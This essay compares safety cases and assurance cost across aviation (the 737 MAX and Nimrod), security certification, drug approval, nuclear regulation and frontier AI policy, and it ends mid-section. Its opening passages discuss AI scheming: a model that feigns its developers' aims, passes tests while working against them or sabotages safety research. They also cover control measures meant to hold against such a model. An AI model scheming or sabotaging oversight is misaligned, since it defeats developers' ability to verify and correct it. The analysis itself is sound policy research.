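In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that companies would have an under 20 per cent chance of making high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, if such AI arrived within four years. A high-assurance safety case is a thorough argument that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25 per cent.

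Greenblatt thinks a safety case would require security against theft that could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts that any company could achieve this in four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

Another is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. Greenblatt saw only about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would turn out well enough to lower his estimate of scheming to about 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would take a further twelvefold reduction. Developers might achieve some of that through control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the AI is scheming. Greenblatt gave a 40 per cent chance that control could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive.

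Earlier AI systems could help with the research. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need high-assurance safety cases, since a scheming AI could sabotage the safety research.

These probabilities are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on the assessor's starting point. His reasons also involve different kinds of limits. Strong security is mostly a matter of time, money and inconvenience, so a company under less competitive pressure could make its security stronger. Ruling out scheming is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's problem, because a scheming model would try to pass the tests.

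Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the 2024 proposals for AI safety cases, is more hopeful. He thinks careful researchers could become more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system was safe. They would start with an AI they trusted on limited tasks, have it help establish the safety of a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process with each new system. But a chain of ten such steps, each 99 per cent reliable, is only about 90 per cent reliable. Even 95 per cent confidence would leave twenty times as much doubt as Greenblatt's limit allows.

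Greenblatt has since argued that transparency efforts should focus on risk reports instead of safety cases, partly because he expects that companies won't be able to make strong safety cases. A risk report can still be useful even if its conclusion is that the risk is high.

### What an incomplete case is good for

A safety case that falls short can still show a developer where to work next. The August report makes clear how much depends on the claim about covert capabilities, so research on that claim should come before more evidence for the others. METR's criticism of the February survey led to specific recommendations, including a larger sample and measures that would give earlier warning. Clymer says thinking about safety cases made him take more seriously failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

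Greenblatt worries about the opposite effect, that researchers who set out to write a safety case may start looking for reasons to call the model safe. They may also spend their time on tests that could support the case but would not change anyone's decision if they revealed a danger.

Bloomfield and Rushby share the worry and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They want safety case authors to write down every serious doubt, attach it to the claim it threatens, and either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk. They also recommend separate counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. These practices make a one-sided case harder to write, but only if the authors are willing to list doubts that could delay a release.

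Feakins and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, because most AI safety cases begin only after the model is finished. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms a finished product "paper safety".

For biological weapons, the approach Feakins and colleagues favour would begin with the training data. Developers would record the hazard, decide what to change in training, add safeguards for the remaining risk, and name the person who accepted any risk still left. They would keep the record up to date until they retired the model.

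This would add a kind of evidence that tests cannot provide. If engineers remove dangerous material from the training data, they can check the data directly, whether or not the model recognises tests. The argument resembles the one about a reactor with too little fissile material, but it is weaker. Feakins and colleagues concede that there is too much training data for developers to remove the hazard completely, and that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work for frontier AI.

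It is also not known how much safer a careful process makes a model. Frontier developers have no record comparable to aviation's long experience with its process, and they change their methods with almost every model.

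## Cases in which cost lowered the assurance demanded

Because nobody can measure how much safety a careful process adds, managers often struggle to justify its cost. They can also reduce that cost without openly breaking a rule. The makers of the aircraft brakes described earlier could do so in four ways:

- class a brake failure as hazardous instead of catastrophic, which lowers the assurance level
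- narrow the claim, for example to landings on dry runways
- accept weaker evidence, such as a simulation in place of a test on a real runway
- persuade the regulator to drop a requirement, or to postpone it until the next model

Any of these changes may be justified. Restricting an aircraft to dry runways makes sense if it flies only in the desert. Assurance can also fall for reasons unrelated to money, so it matters whether the people involved gave cost as their reason or outsiders inferred it later.

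### How Boeing classified MCAS

In 2011 Boeing, facing competition from a new Airbus, decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to be mounted further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to pitch up too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

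Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a major failure condition, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The rules allow a major failure condition to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

The classification depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would notice the movement at once, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots tried this in a simulator, but the engineers only made the stabiliser move. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The crews of the two aircraft faced all of this at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

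Boeing already had evidence that a slow reaction could be fatal. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS movement and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

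In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The committee's staff say that Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and did not change its classification. Both accounts can be true, because pilots can judge the effect of a stabiliser movement without anyone analysing what might cause it.

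The evidence that cost influenced the classification is indirect. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models, so the engineers may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to cost.

### One sensor

Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. This was acceptable because Boeing had not rated the function as dangerous enough to need both in its hazard assessment. If Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic, the design would have broken the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

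In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Engineers discussed false readings again in June 2016 and, according to the minutes, concluded that no redesign was needed. They expected other systems to react to the failure and thought the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison.

Boeing knew how to use two sensors, because its earlier version of MCAS, for a US Air Force tanker, used two. That version could also move the stabiliser only once each time it activated. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the 737 MAX's return to service, lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so the price of parts does not explain why Boeing designed MCAS to use only one.

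### A million dollars an aircraft

The records on pilot training give much clearer evidence of a cost motive. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the House committee puts the possible cost to Boeing at $200 million to nearly $400 million. *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, a white paper by one FAA engineer, Dostert, puts it at $280 million.

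The chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In May 2013 he had listed MCAS among the things that might make this harder. Later that month, other employees discussed how to describe MCAS. Their entry in a company database begins, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", and mentions changes to manuals and training.

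They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who did approval work on the FAA's behalf agreed with the plan.

Boeing replies that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from the regulator. But a joint review by several countries' aviation authorities found that the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The reviewers thought FAA engineers would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known all the details.

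In 2016 the FAA approved computer-based training that it expected to take about two hours, though Boeing had been prepared for up to 16. At Boeing's request, the FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, Boeing accepted simulator training only in January 2020, after both crashes.

### Smaller savings on the same aircraft

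The committee's staff also found weaker safety evidence and relaxed requirements. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The stated purpose was to lower the programme's costs. There is no evidence that the extra testing would have exposed the problem with MCAS.

The FAA also exempted the 737 MAX from a rule that would have required a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing had argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. Dostert believes that complying with the rule would have prevented the accidents, while the committee's staff say only that such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

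Another alert should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that this alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, and planned to repair it in 2020, when it released a new version of the aircraft. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety. Combining the repair with the release was presumably cheaper, but the committee's staff cite no document that gives cost as the reason.

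The FAA still certified the 737 MAX. Elwell (2019), then acting head of the FAA, testified in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* that certification took five years and included 297 test flights, and that the agency was directly involved in the MCAS safety review. The US transport department's inspector general later concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The rules left so much to Boeing's judgement that it could save money without breaking them.

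After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. At the $10 million per life assumed earlier, that is $29 billion of harm, or about 70 times the largest possible discount to Southwest. Better assurance would easily have been worth its cost to society if it had led Boeing to fix the design.

### The Nimrod's paper safety case

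A safety case can be long and expensive and still contain poor evidence. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The duct and the refuelling equipment had been a danger for decades.

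Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find this kind of hazard, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. But when BAE presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence, that QinetiQ had approved work it had not properly checked, and that ministry staff had failed to supervise either company.

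Haddon-Cave blamed a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. People who believe this will see a safety case as paperwork that confirms what they already know. But by the 3/*r* rule, a good record is only weak evidence that a rare fire won't happen. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

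Cost pressure is well documented in the ministry as a whole. Haddon-Cave described years of cuts and reorganisation after 1998, including a target to reduce the cost of military logistics by a fifth, and concluded that these had distracted officials from airworthiness. Any particular mistake in the safety case is harder to trace to a lack of money. The people who left hazards open had been paid to assess them, and a larger budget might have lengthened the document without improving the assessment.

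Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general for being too long, relying on outside contractors, and spending effort on old design documents instead of asking the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He wanted shorter cases that were proportionate to the risk and written mainly by the aircraft's operators.

### Why the US government abandoned high EALs

The US government deliberately retreated from high Common Criteria levels. From about 2009, NIAP, which runs the American scheme, stopped basing its evaluations on evaluation assurance levels (EALs) and moved to protection profiles, which list the security features and tests required for one type of product, such as a firewall. A company that had paid for an EAL4 evaluation could no longer use the higher level to stand out from competitors in the American scheme.

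NIAP's stated reasons included time and cost. It wanted to finish evaluations within about six months, when an EAL4 evaluation could take up to two years. It also wanted different laboratories to reach the same result, which was difficult when each company wrote its own security claims and each laboratory decided how to check them.

In 2014 the countries that accept each other's certificates made a similar change. They had recognised evaluations up to EAL4, but their new agreement covers only EAL1 and EAL2 unless a jointly written protection profile requires more.

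Under the new approach, evaluators examine less of the product's design, but a company can no longer leave out an awkward feature if the profile requires it. Nobody can say which approach makes products safer, because NIAP never collected the results of the old one.

In 2011 the US National Security Agency withdrew a protection profile at the very top of the assurance scale. It covered separation kernels, small operating systems that keep secret and ordinary data apart, and Green Hills had obtained a certificate above EAL6 under it. The agency officially attributed the withdrawal to a limit of certification rather than to cost, explaining that a certified kernel did not, by itself, give enough confidence in the larger system built around it. LOCK's developers had run into the same limit with the Standard Mail Guard.

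### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Legislators and companies have already relaxed some of the assurance rules for frontier AI, though no catastrophe has tested them. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care".

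"Reasonable assurance" requires the developer to have enough evidence that the model's risk is acceptable, while "reasonable care" requires the developer to do what a careful developer would do. A company can therefore meet the second standard even if nobody knows how to show that its model is safe. Since no method yet supports a strong safety case for the most capable models, replacing the first standard with the second could greatly reduce the assurance demanded.

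Reasonable care also depends directly on cost. In a 1947 American negligence case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is at fault for omitting a precaution if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is nearly the same as the formula (*p* − *q*) × *H* for how much assurance is worth. Under this test, a developer could defend leaving out an expensive check by arguing that it would have averted little harm.

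Wiener said that the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic had asked for a law that held companies responsible for catastrophes rather than letting officials enforce detailed rules beforehand. It argued that the science of AI safety was too new for rigid requirements. The debate also included worries about cost and competition, and other companies warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive developers out of California.

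There was also a legal argument for changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Courts have applied reasonable care for generations, whereas developers feared that a judge might treat reasonable assurance as close to a guarantee. Under the bill's text, reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty, which weakens the argument but does not remove it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court decided how much the two standards differed.

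### Companies that loosened their own rules

A safety framework is easier to change than a law, because the company that has to follow it also writes it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

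In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its framework's requirement to protect the model's weights from theft. The revision excluded some attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already have access to the systems that handle the weights. The timing suggests but does not prove that Anthropic could not have met the broader requirement by the release date. The company may also have decided that the original wording covered more than it had intended.

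Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Its new framework replaced that promise with weaker commitments and with recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Keeping a promise to wait for adequate evidence is also very expensive when nobody knows how to produce that evidence.

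Kaplan's argument has some force. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful developers, and the world may be no safer. But every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument is also strongest for a company that is more careful than its competitors, and a company is badly placed to judge whether it is.

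The 2026 framework weakened some commitments, but it also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, which have given METR and other outsiders much more to criticise than before. Anthropic later delayed training anyway, so a company may still choose to pause without having firmly promised to. But outsiders will find it much harder to hold a company to a pause it hasn't promised.

### Europe's later deadlines

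The EU has postponed requirements instead of rewriting them. Its AI Act imposes duties on makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control medical devices. They must manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that their systems comply before selling them. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

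Cost was openly part of the argument for the delay. The Commission presented the delay as one of several measures to simplify digital rules, which together were meant to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness.

The Commission's other reason was that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that set out how to comply. Without them, each company would have had to interpret the requirements itself and might have paid for the wrong tests. Waiting for the standards could therefore save money without losing much useful assurance.

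The delay still has a lasting effect because most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A company that sells a hiring tool in 2027 may avoid the duties for years. The delay does not affect the separate rules for general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of how much assurance Europe will demand from frontier developers.

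### When less work is better

Some assurance work, such as the late document updates reported in NASA's survey, contributes nothing to safety, and cost pressure can help remove it. Haddon-Cave's complaints about long safety cases concern similar work. Rushby's argument that a tailored safety case can give stronger assurance for less money depends on finding and dropping such work.

A loss of assurance can be hard to recognise. Rushby warns that an alternative to MC/DC could test the code just as thoroughly but lose MC/DC's other benefits, which are detailed requirements and the discovery of unreachable code. A manager who wants to cut costs may replace MC/DC without knowing what is lost.

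A tailored case also gives up some protection. Rushby notes that a standard has a community behind it, with shared skills and long experience, while the people writing a single safety case may have little outside support. They will also be under pressure to finish it cheaply. Before dropping a check, a developer should at least be able to say which hazard it was meant to address and what addresses that hazard now. Boeing could not have given a good answer for the sensor failure that was missing from its simulator tests.

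### What accident inquiries leave out

The 737 MAX and the Nimrod are well documented because they crashed. The House committee investigating the 737 MAX received about 600,000 pages of records. Engineers on a successful aircraft may have written many similar e-mails about cost and training, but nobody searches its files as thoroughly.

Suppose investigators would find such e-mails in 90 per cent of programmes that ended in a disaster and in 80 per cent of those that did not. Finding them would then raise the estimated probability of a disaster only slightly. The true percentages are unknown. Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right, so they may give it more weight than a reasonable engineer would have at the time, when it was one of hundreds.

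The AI cases have a different bias, because they were noticed only when people disagreed about them in public. Companies may have relaxed or strengthened other checks without announcing it. The changes in the AI cases also cannot yet be judged by their outcomes.

These cases show how cost can lower assurance, but not how often it does so or how often the result is harmful. To estimate those frequencies, researchers would need a random sample of projects, including uneventful ones. They could then ask independent engineers to classify the same hazards without knowing the budget or the deadline, and see how often the companies had chosen a lower class than the engineers did.

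## What regulators are rewarded and blamed for

A company that cuts its assurance costs usually needs a regulator to accept the cheaper assurance. Regulators' own incentives can lead them to demand too little evidence or more than is worth paying for, depending largely on who notices their mistakes.

### Two mistakes, unequal blame

A regulator can approve something harmful, or it can refuse or delay something good. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on American drug approvals, calls these Type I and Type II errors.

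If an approved drug kills patients, journalists can name the victims and the officials who approved it, but if a good drug arrives two years late, the people who died waiting mostly never knew it could have saved them. Suppose a new drug has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people a year. Approving it would save a net 800 lives a year on average. But an official who expects ten times as much blame for a death caused by an approved drug as for a death caused by the lack of one will count the 100 expected deaths as 1,000. That exceeds the 900 expected lives saved, so the official will refuse approval.

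Some of the blame is also undeserved. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes an argument by the political scientists Carpenter and Ting that withdrawing a drug does not prove the regulator was wrong to approve it. The side effect may have been too rare for any trial to reveal. Officials who expect to be blamed even for bad luck have another reason to delay approval.

### What the drug studies found

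In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug turned out to have harmed thousands of babies in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Few officials, if any, seem to have become famous for approving a good drug early.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, which argues for faster approval, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the law had not measurably made drugs safer but had greatly slowed the arrival of new ones, leaving consumers worse off. A year later, Wardell described a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for drugs already on sale in Britain. New drugs were already becoming rarer before 1962, and they became rarer in other countries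 too, so *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* goes too far in calling this evidence devastating.

The FDA's usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimise the total expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, it was 27.9 per cent. Many more useless drugs would pass, but these patients lose little by trying one compared with missing a drug that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2 per cent, stricter than the usual standard.

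These results suggest that a single fixed standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. Fear of blame alone would not explain this, because it would make the FDA too strict about every disease.

Victims of delay can also organise. In the 1980s AIDS patients and their supporters protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency began to approve drugs for deadly diseases faster. Since 1992 drug companies have paid part of the cost of the FDA's reviews in return for deadlines on its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data.

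Most research on what influences the FDA looks at how quickly it makes decisions. Ten of the 15 studies in the review of drug approvals used speed as their main measure, and according to the review, such findings may not apply to whether the FDA approves a drug.

### Why the FAA delegates

Regulators also face pressure to say yes. They often have small budgets and depend on the companies' expertise, while politicians want quick decisions. Over time a regulator may start to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. All of these problems came up in 2019, when the US Senate questioned Elwell, the FAA's acting head, about the 737 MAX crashes.

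According to Aviation Today, Elwell said the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all certification in-house. He also said that working with manufacturers gave the FAA knowledge it could not get otherwise. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the FAA had tried to do "safety on the cheap, which is neither cheap nor safe". A newspaper report that safety engineers had felt pressure to approve designs for business reasons also came up at the hearing.

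That September, in *FAA Aviation Certification*, Elwell testified that the FAA delegated about 94 per cent of analysis and testing, mostly routine and lower-risk work, and that 79 organisations held this authority. The agency still decided which rules applied and whether to grant the certificate. Its engineers and test pilots had spent 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX, equivalent to about 12 people working full-time for five years.

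Elwell was defending delegation, so he had reason to choose a high estimate. But if the $1.8 billion is a yearly cost, ending delegation would have to save 180 lives a year to justify it, at the $10 million per life assumed earlier. The two crashes killed 346 people, or about 35 a year over a decade. Boeing also lost about $20 billion in the crisis, or $2 billion a year over the same period. Ending delegation entirely might just have been worth its cost, but only if it was certain to prevent both crashes. Taking back only the riskiest decisions would cost far less.

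### Delegation after the crashes

Congress broadly chose that cheaper course. In October 2018, the month of the first crash, it had passed a law telling the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020 it passed another that tightened control:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and how they work.
- The FAA must approve each employee who does delegated work on airliners.
- Before delegating checks on a critical new design feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
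- Managers who interfere with employees doing delegated work can face fines.

The assumptions about pilots were what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX. The FAA also took over issuing the final inspection certificates for individual aircraft, first for the 737 MAX in 2019 and then for the 787 in 2022. It gave some of that work back to Boeing in September 2025.

Delegation therefore continued under closer supervision, and approvals slowed. Boeing first planned to deliver its 777X in 2020, but by late 2025 it expected the first delivery in 2027, though technical problems caused part of the delay.

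### Britain's nuclear rules

The best-known examples of excessive regulation come from nuclear power. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for a small reactor design, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified in 2023. Some of that money paid for design work NuScale would have needed anyway. But the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it has little financial reason to finish quickly.

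The British government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success".

One example is a Japanese-American reactor design whose fuel pool was on an upper floor, as is standard for its type. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected, citing a limit on lifting heights at a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

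Companies often add to the cost themselves. One told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper modular building method because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. An unnecessary safety feature may cost a company less than arguing about it, especially if the company faces little competition and can pass on the expense. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, however, did argue over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

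Good performance can also make the rules stricter. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered its target radiation doses because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had not changed much. The target for people living near a nuclear site is now 0.02 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical care.

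Fish protection at the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station has cost £700 million, and the Fingleton review says it will save about 550 fish a year across five species. Over an assumed 60-year life, that comes to about £21,000 per fish.

### The case for strict review

Campaign groups say that Fingleton's taskforce began by assuming regulation was to blame for delays. In *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce* (2025), the ONR-NGO Forum points to other causes, including complicated technology and poor project management, and suspects that "more proportionate" really means "more lenient". It cites a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of the ONR's stakeholders called the regulator proportionate and only 9 per cent disagreed, none of them at sites building new reactors.

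The survey undermines Fingleton less than it seems to, because companies that add unnecessary features before anyone asks may still be satisfied with the regulator, and companies that fear the regulator may not criticise it. But Fingleton's evidence is hard to check, because the taskforce did not cite the submissions behind its case studies, partly to let people speak openly. CIEEM, the ecologists' professional body, also says in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the taskforce had no environmental scientists.

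Stirling and Johnstone object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the review neglects very unlikely accidents that would do enormous harm. This is the most serious objection. Cutting the spending on tiny risks in Fingleton's examples should do little damage, but a general push for speed would also affect the checks against a disaster. A decade without an accident would not show whether those checks had become too weak.

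Public trust is another reason for caution. Katy Huff, a former US nuclear energy official, writes in Scientific American that people accept radiation risks because they believe credible experts have set cautious limits. If she is right, relaxing a limit that has little direct effect on health could still make new reactors harder to build by reducing that trust.

AI companies have become part of this dispute because their data centres need electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that the companies' claims of urgency have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety principles.

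The British government has mostly sided with Fingleton. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promises the ONR a legal objective to further growth, climate and national security goals, which would give the regulator a reason to care about delay. It also plans to raise specialists' pay. But in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reports an assessment that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by September.

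### How much a company must spend

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have often taken this to mean that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company must therefore pay for a measure that costs up to *F* times the expected harm it averts:

*F* × (*p* − *q*) × *H*

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets *F*, the disproportion factor, at 1. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 when a risk is at the regulator's upper limit and 1 when it has fallen to the target level. A factor above 1 partly offsets a company's temptation to exaggerate costs and play down risks.

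The rule does not always require a company to spend. Another change to the same reactor design added air filters that cut radiation exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. For a member of the public, that is 0.0001 millisieverts a year, which lowers the risk of death by about 5 in a billion. One of Fingleton's comparisons implies that the Treasury values a life at about £2 million. At that value, the filters are worth about a penny per person per year, or ten pence if the benefit is multiplied by 10.

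The same rule can justify very large spending to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that an AI model kills a million people. It saves 100 lives a year on average, worth £200 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to £2 billion a year. The $1.1 billion budget estimated earlier for a large developer's testing and safeguards falls between £200 million and £2 billion, so whether the law required it could depend on the factor chosen. At $10 million per life, the limits would be $1 billion without the factor and $10 billion with it.

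A British nuclear inspector would probably use the higher factor or refuse permission. The ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. This risk is ten times that limit, and far more people would die.

The legal basis of the factor is uncertain. Fingleton quotes a Supreme Court judge who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Fingleton recommends replacing it with a test of what is proportionate, but the government has decided to keep the term and define it in law.

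### When experts disagree about the probability

For AI, the factor matters much less than the probability. The table prices the same safeguard using three estimates of the yearly risk it removes.

| Yearly chance removed | Expected deaths avoided per year | Required spending, factor of 1 | Required spending, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | £20 billion | £200 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | £200 million | £2 billion |
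| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | £200,000 | £2 million |

Informed people could defend any of these rows, so the rule doesn't limit a developer that wants to avoid the expense or a regulator that wants the safeguard. The developer can choose an expert who believes the lowest figure, and the regulator can choose one who believes the highest.

An official who averages the estimates must still decide how much weight to give each one. Giving 1 per cent weight to the highest figure and 99 per cent to the lowest produces an average of about 1 in 10,000. Raising the weight on the highest to 10 per cent produces about 1 in 1,000. The required spending therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight the official gives the pessimists' estimates, and no test can determine that weight.

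Nuclear engineers can at least use failure records for pumps and valves, but early attempts to calculate the risk of a reactor accident still went wrong. Guerra and Khlaaf describe a 1975 American study that overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979.

A regulator can avoid the calculation, and the probability estimate it needs, by requiring whatever the most careful companies already do. But this can create the same ratchet as in nuclear power. A developer may hesitate to try an expensive safeguard if the regulator might then make it a permanent requirement.

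### AI regulators in December 2026

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a frontier model. Unlike a new drug, a model can therefore be sold if the regulator does nothing, and no official can be blamed for approving it. If the regulator withdraws a popular model, millions of users will notice at once, whereas few patients notice a drug that never arrived. AI regulators are therefore likely to be too lenient until a disaster happens, and may then become too strict.

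The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine based on the previous year's revenue is a weak deterrent for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion, so the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $135 million. By the earlier estimate, delaying a new model costs Anthropic about $19 million a day, so a developer that skipped a check to save more than a week could gain more than it paid in fines. A fine in 2027, based on 2026 revenue, could be many times larger. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, if the Commission is willing to use it.

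The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and other policies. Anthropic moved nearly as many technical employees to safety work in late 2026 alone. Governments also struggle to match the pay of AI companies, and the British government admits it has had the same problem with nuclear specialists.

The main British and American testing bodies began without legal power to demand a model or stop its release. Britain's AISI has had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart has had far less money, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. In 2025 the US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

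AISI's recent cyber tests show that a small body can still discover a great deal. But a tester that relies on voluntary access has to consider whether a developer will respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. The tester also cannot make the developer act on its findings.

### Who pays the auditor

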